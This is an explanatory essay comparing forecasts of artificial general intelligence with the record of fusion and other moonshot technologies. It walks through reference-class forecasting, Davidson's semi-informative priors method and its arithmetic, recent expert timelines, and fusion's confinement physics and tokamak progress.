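# AGI compared with fusion, nanotechnology and other moonshot technologies: likelihood, timing, consequences and the choice of reference class

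## The claims about AGI and the idea of a reference class

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at comparable cost. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several other companies are trying to build it. AGI is a moonshot technology, meaning a very ambitious one that a funded research effort is openly trying to develop, with uncertain success. The name comes from the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon in 1969. Fusion power and molecular nanotechnology are also moonshots. Fusion power would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, the process that powers the Sun, and molecular nanotechnology would use programmable machines to build objects atom by atom. Researchers have worked on fusion since the middle of the last century and on molecular nanotechnology for decades, but neither is commercially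 available yet.

Many forecasters think AGI is likelier, nearer and more consequential than fusion, nanotechnology and other moonshot technologies. Others respond that AGI belongs in the same reference class, and that these technologies' record of missed dates should lower expectations of it. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) compared two dates that the head of Google DeepMind had given for AGI. A reader replied that fusion, too, is always five to ten years away.

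### Likelihood, timing and consequence

A technology can be likely, near or consequential without being the other two. A crewed landing on Mars needs no new physics and will probably happen some day, but it may be decades off and would change little for people who stay on Earth. A supersonic airliner whose makers promise passengers within three years will arrive soon if it arrives at all, but the firm may well go bankrupt, and success would only shorten some journeys. Molecular nanotechnology would remake manufacturing if it worked as its proponents describe, but that does not make it likely to work, or to work soon.

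Evidence can also be divided by whether it bears on likelihood, timing or consequences. Fusion's missed dates are evidence about timing. They lower the odds of eventual success only to the extent that a long delay suggests an obstacle nobody can remove, and they are not evidence about how valuable cheap fusion power would be.

Writers who care mostly about consequences often forecast transformative AI, meaning AI of any design that would affect society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AGI is defined by its abilities instead, so either could come without the other. A company might build AGI but keep it for its own use. A narrower system that automated most scientific research might transform the economy while failing at tasks most office workers find easy.

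The effects of AGI can also come long after the ability. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, divide the path into stages. First, a system with the ability exists, probably inside the company that made it. Later, businesses build it into products and everyday work, and then its effects appear in productivity, employment or national security. On this account, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment until 2045 could both be right.

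### Forecasting from similar cases

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained the idea of a reference class with a failure of his own. In the 1970s he led a team in Israel that was writing a school textbook on judgement and decision-making. After about a year, each member wrote down an estimate of how long the rest would take, and the estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight more years, by which time the education ministry had lost interest in it.

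The team had taken what Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky called the inside view, forecasting from the details of the case, such as its plan, mechanism and progress so far. The expert's recollection supplied an outside view, a forecast from the record of similar cases. Most people are struck that the expert had known this record all along and had still written down a hopeful number with everyone else.

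The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg later turned the outside view into a procedure, reference class forecasting, for estimating the cost and duration of large building projects. It has three steps:

1. Choose a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one for their outcomes to be informative.
2. Work out the base rate, which is how often, or how fast, the outcome occurred within that class. A full distribution of outcomes is better than an average.
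3. Compare the present case with the distribution and place it there, moving away from the middle only on good evidence that the case differs.

In Kahneman's story, the reference class was teams writing a new curriculum. The base rate was a 60 per cent chance of finishing, and the teams that finished took seven to ten years. The expert rated Kahneman's team slightly below average, so nothing justified a more optimistic estimate. For AGI, a forecaster might take moonshot technologies as the class, count how many reached their goals and how long they took, and start from those figures.

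An inside view of AGI usually starts from compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* is the best-known example. As Sarma and colleagues describe it, Cotra used estimates of the brain's computing capacity as a benchmark and projected when developers could match it, which gave a median date of about 2050. Later analysts put newer trends into similar models and got dates around 2030. When updated inputs move a forecast by twenty years, it can lead people to look for an outside view.

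The outside view also has a weakness, because someone has to choose the reference class, and any case belongs to many classes with different base rates. This is called the reference class problem. *Multitudinous outside views*, a 2020 essay by a superforecaster (a person with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments), illustrates it with the question of how long Kim Jong Un, then about 37, would live. The life expectancy of North Korean men was 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Perhaps the proper class is dictators, or dictators of small countries, or dictators of small nuclear powers who saw Libya's ruler killed after giving up a weapons programme, a class with only one member. Narrowing the class makes the cases more similar but leaves fewer of them to count.

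The essay argues that a useful reference class depends on a model of what drives the outcome. Its example is Tesla's share price, which then stood at $1,800 after spending 90 per cent of the previous year between $200 and $1,000. Past prices were plainly the wrong class. But if share prices follow a random walk, past prices can still help forecast how much they will move, and the options market already provides an estimate of that. Once a forecaster has such a model, the choice of class matters much less.

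No model of AI progress has that kind of agreement behind it. The essay suggests that the economist Robin Hanson would probably compare AI with other supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet attracted much investment, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, would probably compare it with a sped-up version of the evolution of intelligence. It recommends consulting several reference classes. Readers fairly objected that someone must still decide how much weight to give each class, and that the list of possible classes has no obvious end.

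### When forecasters expect AGI

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. The questions on AGI went out between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and set a demanding and fairly precise standard. The system must be on sale, and running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year in which this will happen if it does.

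The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance at 80 per cent. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent probability by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

These years are conditional on AGI arriving this century. Multiplying 80 per cent by one half gives roughly a 40 per cent chance, on the experts' answers, of AGI by 2050, and the overall chance passes one half only in the later 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians of separate answers do not multiply exactly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the panel's next wave, which dealt with harms, and the institute planned to cover benefits in the wave after that. The answers on AGI's date therefore predate an autumn in which several prominent forecasters moved their own dates earlier.

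In December 2025 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 50 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* (2025), he expected "full AGI", which would also cover feats such as new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years after that. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* shows that he was still comfortable with the 50 per cent figure in September 2026.

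Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI much more strictly. It would need every cognitive ability that people have, up to inventing general relativity or a new genre of art, as well as physical skill. Marcus shares this definition and expects nothing to meet it this decade. In January 2026 Hassabis predicted AGI in five to ten years, and a few months later he predicted it around 2030, give or take a year. By October his estimate was two or three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The article adds that he had acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public pay attention, which is a reason to treat the exact numbers with some care.

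The shortest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), posted on 10 November, forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. A company has one when it would rather keep its AI and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The forecast assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development.

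A report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, influenced Lifland and colleagues most. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of under 4 per cent. Such a large surprise is a reason to expect faster progress, but also to distrust the model behind the forecast, and the group has reached no firm view on what the model got wrong. Their simpler extrapolations, which do not depend on the full model, still give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, though several rely on figures from or about Anthropic.

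Other observers took the METR report more calmly. The blogger TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the trends. Naam finds that in OpenAI's own work, the length of tasks that AI completes with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's benchmark implied. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company whose acceleration METR estimated, so Naam's finding and METR's estimate could both be correct.

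Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. His median date for "full automation" is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Patel's introduction to the debate does not define the phrase, and if full automation includes physical work, it requires more than the panel's AGI does.

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023 about two milestones. Sarma and colleagues report median forecasts of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for "full automation of labor". They suggest that the later date reflects the need for deployment as well as ability, but they also list the 69-year gap among the effects of framing. Framing looks like the stronger explanation,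 because Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones. A machine that outperforms people at every task can presumably do every job, so much of the gap seems to be an artefact of how people answer such questions.

By contrast, Legg's dates for his two definitions are only three to six years apart, and some of the disagreement between forecasters is the reverse of what their definitions would lead us to expect, with the stricter definition getting the earlier date. The AI Futures Project's system for automating white-collar work must be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel requires only better than the 90th percentile, but its median date is about two decades later. The panel also has conditions about price, public sale and majority agreement, and it answered half a year earlier.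 Those differences might account for several years of the gap, but they seem unlikely to account for twenty.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tried to apply one definition to forecasts from 15 people and groups: the point at which AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than humans. It acknowledged that some of the forecasts fit this definition only loosely. The medians still differed by years, but everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date.

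The forecasts of Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project can be compared most directly, because Patel asked both about a "software-only singularity". In this event, AI systems improve AI research using roughly fixed computing hardware and data, and each improvement speeds up the next until years of progress fit into months. Erdil gives it a 10 to 20 per cent chance within three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50 per cent. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that the loop would get far before it stalled. Kokotajlo thinks that AI research will probably be fully automated in 2027, and that today's weaknesses, such as the enormous amount of data AI needs to learn, will then disappear fairly quickly.

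## A 2021 estimate built from the record of other research fields

Erdil and Kokotajlo both argue from the details of AI research. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson examines how far a forecaster can get without those details. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. Once a year this person learns how many people work on AI, how much compute they use and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what probability this person should give, at the start of 2021, to AGI by the end of 2036.

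Davidson's estimate was about 8 per cent, with anything from 1 to 18 per cent defensible. His method matters more than the number because most of the same arithmetic can be applied to fusion or any other moonshot.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to estimate the chance of an event from its past record alone. His example was the sunrise. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and started by assuming that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The formula in effect adds one success and one failure to the record, so the estimate never reaches 0 or 1.

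For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and by the end of 2020 there had been 64 trials and no successes. The rule gives a chance of 1/66 for 2021, then 1/67 for 2022 if there is no success in 2021, and so on. The chance of no success in the 16 years to the end of 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. This simplifies to 65/81, or 80 per cent, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

The formula's starting estimate is too high. Before any trial it gives 1/2, so a forecaster using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. Ambitious research almost never succeeds that fast. An estimate that starts far too high will still be too high after 64 failures, because only the failures have lowered it. Open Philanthropy's summary of the report compares this to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another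 month. Anyone who knows about buildings would expect it to last longer.

The result for the early years also depends on the length of a trial, which is an arbitrary choice. With two-year trials, the chance of AGI in the first decade falls from 91 to 83 per cent, and with one-month trials it rises to 99 per cent.

A reader commenting on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, a forum post about the report, was still tempted to keep Laplace's rule, partly because the scientists at Dartmouth had been so optimistic. Davidson replied that he was not sure they would have gone as high as 50 per cent for the first year, and that such confidence would have been a mistake anyway. The arithmetic supports him. The probability of 64 failures in a row was only 1 in 65 under Laplace's rule, but 82 per cent if the chance of success in the first year was 1/300, the figure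 Davidson eventually chose. Someone who gave the two assumptions equal weight in 1956 should have given the second about 98 per cent by 2020.

### The four inputs and the update rule

Davidson kept Laplace's method but made four of its settings adjustable:

- The start date is the year from which failures count. He mostly used 1956.
- The trial is the unit of effort, which is a calendar year in the simplest version.
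- The first-trial probability is the chance of success assigned to the first unit of effort, before any failure. Laplace's value is 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes controls how firmly the forecaster holds to that first estimate as failures accumulate. Laplace's value is 1.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there is one virtual success, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is 1/(N + n). By the same cancelling as before, the chance of success within the next m years is m/(N + n + m − 1). The chance of success within the first N − 1 years is one half, so N is roughly the number of years a forecaster would have expected the project to take. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2.

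With v virtual successes, the yearly chance after n failures becomes 1/(N + n/v). Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to the report, gives the example of a forecaster who starts at 1/100 and then sees 100 failures. With one virtual success, the estimate halves to 1/200, while with ten it falls only to 1/110. Davidson thought ten made the estimate respond too little, since a century of failure should noticeably lower an estimate that began at 1/100. He thought a tenth of a virtual success made it respond far too much, because it would fall to 1/1,100. He preferred values between a half and one, and within that range the choice makes little difference to the calendar-year result.

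The start date has only a modest effect on the estimate if each year is weighted by its technological progress. With N at 300, counting from 1956 gives a 4.2 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. One could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since about 5000 BC, and starting then cuts the chance to 0.22 per cent if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year in the 1990s. When Davidson weighted the years by technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 shrank to the equivalent of 139 modern ones, and the estimate rose to 3.1 per cent. Starting in 2000, when enough computing power to match a brain first became affordable, gives 4.8 per cent.

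### Four reference classes

The remaining input, the first-trial probability, affects the estimate most. Davidson used four reference classes to choose it, and he called all the resulting arguments fairly weak.

He gave most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is openly trying to develop. He listed 11 successes of such fields, which took a median of 75 years. That median alone would make N about 76. But the list leaves out fields that failed, and AGI may be harder than most of the goals on it, so his cautious estimate gave AGI a 25 per cent chance within the first 100 years of effort, which makes N about 300. His optimistic estimate was 50 per cent within 50 years. He thought it hard to justify less than 3 per cent within a century, given how often research fields have reached their goals.

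Another reference class consists of past developments that transformed work and society. Davidson counted two: the Neolithic Revolution, which brought farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Two in 10,000 years averages one in 5,000 per year, but technology advances much faster now than it did in the Stone Age. He therefore assumed that the chance of a transformative development in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, which gives about 1/130 for a modern year. This is a ceiling on the annual chance of AGI, because AGI is only one of the developments that might transform society. The ceiling is not very firm, because it rests on two cases at most, and neither was clearly as large a change as AGI would be.

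The data on mathematical conjectures are better but less relevant to AGI. The research group AI Impacts had studied how long notable conjectures take to resolve and found that an open one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. The comparison might be informative if AGI needs a single deep insight, but Davidson doubted that it does and gave this class the least weight.

The remaining class, transformative technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020, serves as a check on the method. If a serious research effort is enough to give AGI a fair chance, it should give the same chance to every other ambitious technology with a similar effort behind it. The sum of those chances should not far exceed the number of breakthroughs that actually occur. Davidson assumed that there were ten such technologies and that the expected number of successes among them over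 a decade was below 0.5. This gave him a ceiling of 1/100 on the first-trial probability. If the expected number is below 0.25, the ceiling is 1/300.

The formula shows roughly where these ceilings come from. Suppose all ten technologies have 64 years of failure behind them, as AGI did. If N is 100, each has a 5.8 per cent chance of success over the next ten years, which makes 0.58 expected successes in total. If N is 300, the total is 0.27. Laplace's rule gives 1.3, or one transformative technology every seven or eight years, and its results are even less plausible for fields that have only just begun. Davidson put little trust in the exact ceilings, which depend on which technologies are on the list. But the check means that a forecaster cannot cite the success of past research as a reason to expect AGI and then ignore it for fusion or nanotechnology.

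The table gives the figures from each class, with the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows when calendar years are the trials.

| Reference class | Kind of figure | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals of serious research fields | Floor | 1/3,000 | 0.5% |
| | Cautious estimate | 1/300 | 4.2% |
| | Optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 12% |
| Transformative technologies being attempted in 2020 | Ceiling | 1/100 | 8.9% |
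| | Stricter ceiling | 1/300 | 4.2% |
| Past transformative developments | Ceiling | 1/130 | 7.7% |
| Mathematical conjectures | Estimate | 1/170 | 6.4% |

Davidson combined these informally and favoured a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. If he had to pick one number, it would be 1/300 or perhaps somewhat higher.

### AGI and fusion by the same formula

With N at 300, 64 failures and 16 years to go, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2 per cent. (Epoch AI's guide gives 4 per cent as the first-trial probability itself, but that is a slip. The first-trial probability is a third of one per cent.)

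The 64 years of failure have little effect on this result. They lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364, and if the field had started in 2021, the chance by 2036 would have been 5.1 per cent. A forecaster needs an N of 1,000 or more to reach an estimate of around 1 per cent, which means having believed in 1956 that AGI would probably take a thousand years or longer. Davidson concluded that failure so far is a good reason to doubt very high estimates but cannot by itself justify an estimate below about 5 per cent.

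This weakens one version of the argument from missed dates. If AI researchers in the 1960s promised AGI within twenty years and did not deliver it, that is a reason to distrust researchers' promises. But someone who never believed them, and expected the work to take centuries, has little reason to become much more pessimistic.

Fusion power fits the first reference class about as well as AGI does. Research began in about 1951, so by the end of 2020 it had gone 69 years without success. With the same N, the chance of success by 2036 is 16/384, which also rounds to 4.2 per cent. If calendar years are the right unit of effort, this method gives no reason to expect AGI before fusion.

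### Counting researchers and compute instead of years

Calendar years are a crude unit, because a field with a thousand researchers presumably gets more done in a year than a field with ten. Davidson therefore also defined a trial as a 1 per cent increase in the total number of years researchers have spent on AI. He used a percentage because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort required, and because ideas tend to get harder to find as a field matures. By this measure, going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 adds about as many trials as going from 10,000 to 20,000.

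He then took 4.3 per cent a year, the average growth of the American research workforce from 1930 to 2014, as the ordinary rate of growth. A field growing at that rate would get the same answer as before. For AI he used about 11 per cent, the annual growth in its peer-reviewed papers over twenty years. On these figures, each calendar year of AI research counted as about two and a half ordinary years.

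Faster growth also lengthens the record of failure, from 64 years to the equivalent of 160, while the 16 years still to come count as 40. The formula then gives 40/(300 + 160 + 40 − 1), or 8 per cent. The chance roughly doubles because, with N at 300, the extra future attempts raise it more than the extra past failures lower it.

The third kind of trial is a 1 per cent increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. It gives the highest estimate and needs the most assumptions. Davidson first had to decide how much compute is equivalent to a given amount of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, which is five and a half halvings. Total research effort had roughly doubled over the same period, so he treated one doubling of research as equal to about five doublings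 of compute.

He also had to guess how much developers would spend. The chance of AGI by 2036 came to 7 per cent if the most expensive training run by then cost $100 million, and 13 per cent if it cost $100 billion. In both cases he assumed that compute would become a hundred times cheaper between 2020 and 2036.

Davidson then averaged these results with others based on biology, such as the amount of computation a human brain performs in its first 30 years, or the amount all animal nervous systems performed during evolution. Some of these count failures only from when developers first used as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks, which was so recent that there were hardly any failures to count. The average over all the methods was 15 per cent. Davidson admitted that the biological estimates departed somewhat from the spirit of the report. They depend on how much computation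 a brain performs and whether AGI needs a similar amount, which are questions about the mechanism, so the 15 per cent is partly an inside view.

In this framework, AGI is more likely than fusion because the inputs to AI research have grown unusually fast. The estimate for a field whose workforce grew at the ordinary rate would stay at about 4 per cent. Fusion also has no obvious counterpart to compute, whose price fell by eleven orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020. How much this raises the probability of AGI depends on whether researchers and compute are what it lacks. Someone who thinks AGI requires an idea that no amount of hardware will supply should give the third method little weight, which would bring their estimate closer to fusion's.

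### The final 8 per cent

To combine the methods, Davidson put 30 per cent of his initial confidence on each of the three kinds of trial and 10 per cent on AGI being impossible. He then adjusted these weights for the absence of AGI by 2020. If one method had implied a 50 per cent chance of no AGI by then and another 25 per cent, the first method's weight relative to the second would double. The combined estimate was 7.5 per cent, which he reported as about 8. His low estimate of 1 per cent combines a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 with no weight on compute. His high estimate of 18 per cent combines a first-trial probability of 1/100 with fast growth and mostly late start dates. He set the weights by intuition and encouraged readers to try their own.

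The same calculation gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2100, with a range from 5 to 35 per cent. Epoch AI lists a 10 per cent chance by about 2044 and a median date after 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI this century, using a definition at least as demanding. Most of that difference presumably comes from evidence that the person in isolation never sees.

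### The estimate at the end of 2026

If nobody builds AGI by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 years of failure, with ten years left until the end of 2036. With N at 300, the chance of AGI in those ten years is 10/379, or 2.6 per cent. Fusion, with 75 years of failure, gets 10/384, also 2.6 per cent. If the unit is researchers instead of years, and their number has kept growing at 11 per cent a year, AGI's chance is about 5 per cent. Davidson made a similar calculation in advance and found that ruling out AGI by 2025 would lower his overall figure from 8.0 to 4.6 per cent.

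The estimate falls from 4.2 to 2.6 per cent almost entirely because the deadline is closer. Six more years without success only lower the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/370. The rule would give the same 2.6 per cent if AI systems had not improved at all since 2020, because it counts whether anyone has succeeded but ignores how close they have come. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the systems of the time were clearly a long way from AGI. After six years of rapid progress, ignoring how close they have come probably makes the figures too low.

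The answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, while the calendar-year formula gives 3.4 per cent. To move from the formula's figure to the experts', a forecaster would need further evidence that is about seven times as probable if AGI is coming by 2039 as it would be otherwise. Starting from the estimate based on the researcher count, a ratio of less than four would be enough. Either ratio requires strong evidence, but a decade of measurements of what AI can do might well provide it. A forecaster can therefore start with a low estimate and end with a much higher one, and most of the argument is about how strong the evidence about AI itself is.

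### Objections

Some critics worried that the method would give a substantial probability to anything, such as the arrival of the Messiah or the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson replied that the inputs would be different for these cases because no serious research field is pursuing them, people have hoped for them for far longer, and there is much more reason to think them impossible. For AGI, the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist. This reply seems right, but it doesn't distinguish AGI from fusion, which also has a serious research field and a working example in the Sun.

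Reviewers also proposed other reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and cheap gold from lead, hard business problems, and the time from a technology's conception to its realisation, as with computers from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing. Davidson did not know what first-trial probabilities these would give. This is the reference class problem again, and using four classes instead of one reduces it without solving it. Robin Hanson, who also reviewed the report, began his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by contrasting papers that state their assumptions at the start with papers in which readers have to search for them. The assumption to look for in Davidson's report is the first-trial probability, since changing it from 1/100 to 1/1,000 lowers the calendar-year result from 8.9 to 1.5 per cent.

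Another reviewer was uncomfortable with reducing so much uncertainty to a single probability, and doubted that such a number was much use without a rule for making decisions. Davidson replied with an example. Suppose that preparing for AGI is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far off, while not preparing is worth 1 in either case. AGI is near on one of five equally credible forecasts and far off on the other four. Averaging the forecasts makes preparing worth 0.6, so it is better not to prepare. But someone who wants to limit the worst possible regret will prepare, because they could lose 2 by not preparing but at most 1 by preparing. Davidson agreed that the choice between these rules mattered and said he had started with the simplest version.

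The most basic complaint is that research does not consist of trials. A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, the version of Epoch AI's guide on the forum LessWrong, argued that "trial" has no clear meaning, so the probability that the first trial succeeds has none either. The commenter added that if every trial has the same chance of success, researchers make no progress from a failure, which is "obvious nonsense". Another reader answered that many models of invention and scientific publishing do treat each paper or patent as a lottery ticket with similar odds. The reply was that success in those models means having any impact at all, such as a few citations, which is very different from building AGI.

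Davidson conceded in the report that the trials are unrealistic, but argued that nothing important depends on them. A forecaster can instead ask how much total effort AGI might take, and the formula then describes one reasonable spread of answers. The length of a trial doesn't matter either, so long as the forecaster adjusts the first-trial probability to match. A forecaster who puts the chance of AGI in the first 20 years at 10 per cent can choose a yearly or monthly probability that produces that figure, and the later results will be practically the same. Davidson thought that any other reasonable spread would change the chance of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two, though he acknowledged that his argument for this was not conclusive. His defence answers the worry about what a trial is fairly well, but the choice of 10 per cent is still just as subjective.

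The objection to assuming a constant chance of success is harder to dismiss, because research builds on itself. AGI may need several separate advances, and it was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson tested versions of the model in which researchers must complete several independent parts to reach AGI, keeping the chance of success in the first century at about 25 per cent. With two parts, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2 to 5.4 per cent, and with a hundred parts it rose to 6.9 per cent. It rose because requiring many parts makes early success very unlikely, which shifts the probability into later decades, including the present one.

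But these versions assume that the forecaster has no idea how many parts are still missing. If three independent parts were known to be missing in 2020, and 64 years of work on each had failed, Laplace's rule would give each a generous 20 per cent chance of being completed by 2036. The chance of completing all three would then be under 1 per cent. If only one part were missing, the chance would be 20 per cent. The person in isolation is not told how many parts are missing, whereas engineers can at least name several of the parts that fusion still lacks.

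## Nuclear fusion power

Physicists worked out in the 1930s how the Sun produces its energy, and American engineers exploded the first full-scale fusion bomb in 1952. A fusion power plant is much harder to build. It has to heat its fuel to around 100 million degrees, hold the fuel together long enough for it to burn, and produce more electricity than it consumes. Experiments now routinely reach that temperature, but none has yet produced more electricity than it consumed.

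### What a fusion plant must achieve

The easiest fuel to burn is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When their nuclei collide fast enough, they fuse into a helium nucleus and release a neutron, which carries away 80 per cent of the energy. At the temperature needed for fusion, the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold the plasma in a doughnut-shaped chamber, away from the walls. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California uses lasers to compress a tiny pellet of fuel, which burns before it can fly apart.

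In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how well a reactor must confine its plasma. Suppose the plasma has density n and temperature T, and that τ is its energy confinement time, roughly how long it would stay hot without further heating. Each cubic metre then loses heat at a rate of 3nT/τ. Fusion supplies heat at a rate of n²RE/4, where R measures how readily the nuclei react at that temperature and E is the energy of the helium nucleus, which stays in the plasma when the neutron escapes. For the heating to match the loss,

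nτ ≥ 12T/(RE)

A plasma that meets this condition keeps itself hot, which physicists call ignition. This simple version ignores the energy that escapes as X-rays. The condition requires both a temperature and a value of nτ, so it is usually called the Lawson criteria. Multiplying both sides by T gives the triple product of density, temperature and confinement time. Between about 100 and 200 million degrees, R grows roughly as the square of T, so the triple product needed for ignition hardly changes and researchers can track progress with one number.

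The triple product can be misleading on its own. Wurzel and Hsu (2025) point out in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* that longer confinement can make up for low density, but nothing can make up for low temperature. In 2018, a shot at Sandia National Laboratories reached a triple product that would be enough for a tokamak to break even at 20 kiloelectronvolts, or about 230 million degrees. The Sandia plasma was far from breaking even because it was at only 2.6 kiloelectronvolts.

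The other common measure is scientific gain, written Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. A Q above 1 is scientific breakeven. Q does not count the electricity that runs the magnets or lasers, or the losses in turning heat into power. John Holdren, a physicist who was President Obama's science adviser, accounts for both in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026). In 2023 the Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, averaged 11.6 megawatts of fusion power over six seconds from 35 megawatts of heating, a Q of about a third. But the machine drew about 500 megawatts of electricity, and the fusion power would have generated about 7. JET was therefore short of electrical breakeven by a factor of 70, and Holdren puts NIF's best shot short by a factor of 80.

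These factors probably exaggerate how far a purpose-built plant would have to go. JET had copper magnets, which waste a lot of power, and NIF's lasers are an old and inefficient design. On the other hand, a plant that only broke even would have no electricity to sell, and it would have to run almost continuously instead of for six seconds.

### Growth until 1995

Wurzel and Hsu compiled the results of several decades of experiments. The table compares the triple products of some leading tokamaks with that of the Soviet T-3, whose results in 1969 persuaded Western laboratories to build their own tokamaks. SPARC and ITER are still under construction, so their figures are projections.

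| Tokamak | Year | Triple product (T-3 = 1) | Scientific gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-3, Soviet Union | 1969 | 1 | negligible |
| Alcator A, United States | 1978 | 1,200 | negligible |
| Alcator C, United States | 1984 | 6,000 | negligible |
| TFTR, United States | 1995 | 40,000 | 0.16 |
| JET, England | 1997 | 24,000 | 0.63 |
| SPARC, United States | 2027 (planned start) | 310,000 | above 10 |
| ITER, France | 2039 (planned) | 370,000 | 10 |

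From T-3 to TFTR, the triple product grew by a factor of 40,000 in 26 years. This averages 50 per cent a year, or a doubling every 20 months, slightly faster than the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years. But growth slowed from about 120 per cent a year until 1978 to 23 per cent a year from then until 1995.

The record triple product for tokamaks then stopped rising. TFTR set it in February 1995, according to Wurzel and Hsu's table (their text gives 1996), and no tokamak in their data has beaten it. A forecaster in 1995 who extended the 50 per cent trend would have expected ITER's planned triple product by about the end of 2000, or by 2006 at the slower rate of the 1980s and early 1990s. ITER's managers now plan to burn deuterium and tritium in 2039.

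TFTR set its record with exceptionally hot plasma, and JET achieved a higher gain two years later with a lower triple product. JET's gain of 0.63 is still the highest of any tokamak. Wurzel and Hsu calculate gains of 0.33 and 0.37 for its later shots, in 2021 and 2023. The operators were practising long pulses for ITER, and those shots released record amounts of fusion energy, 59 and 69 megajoules, so the lower gains don't indicate a decline.

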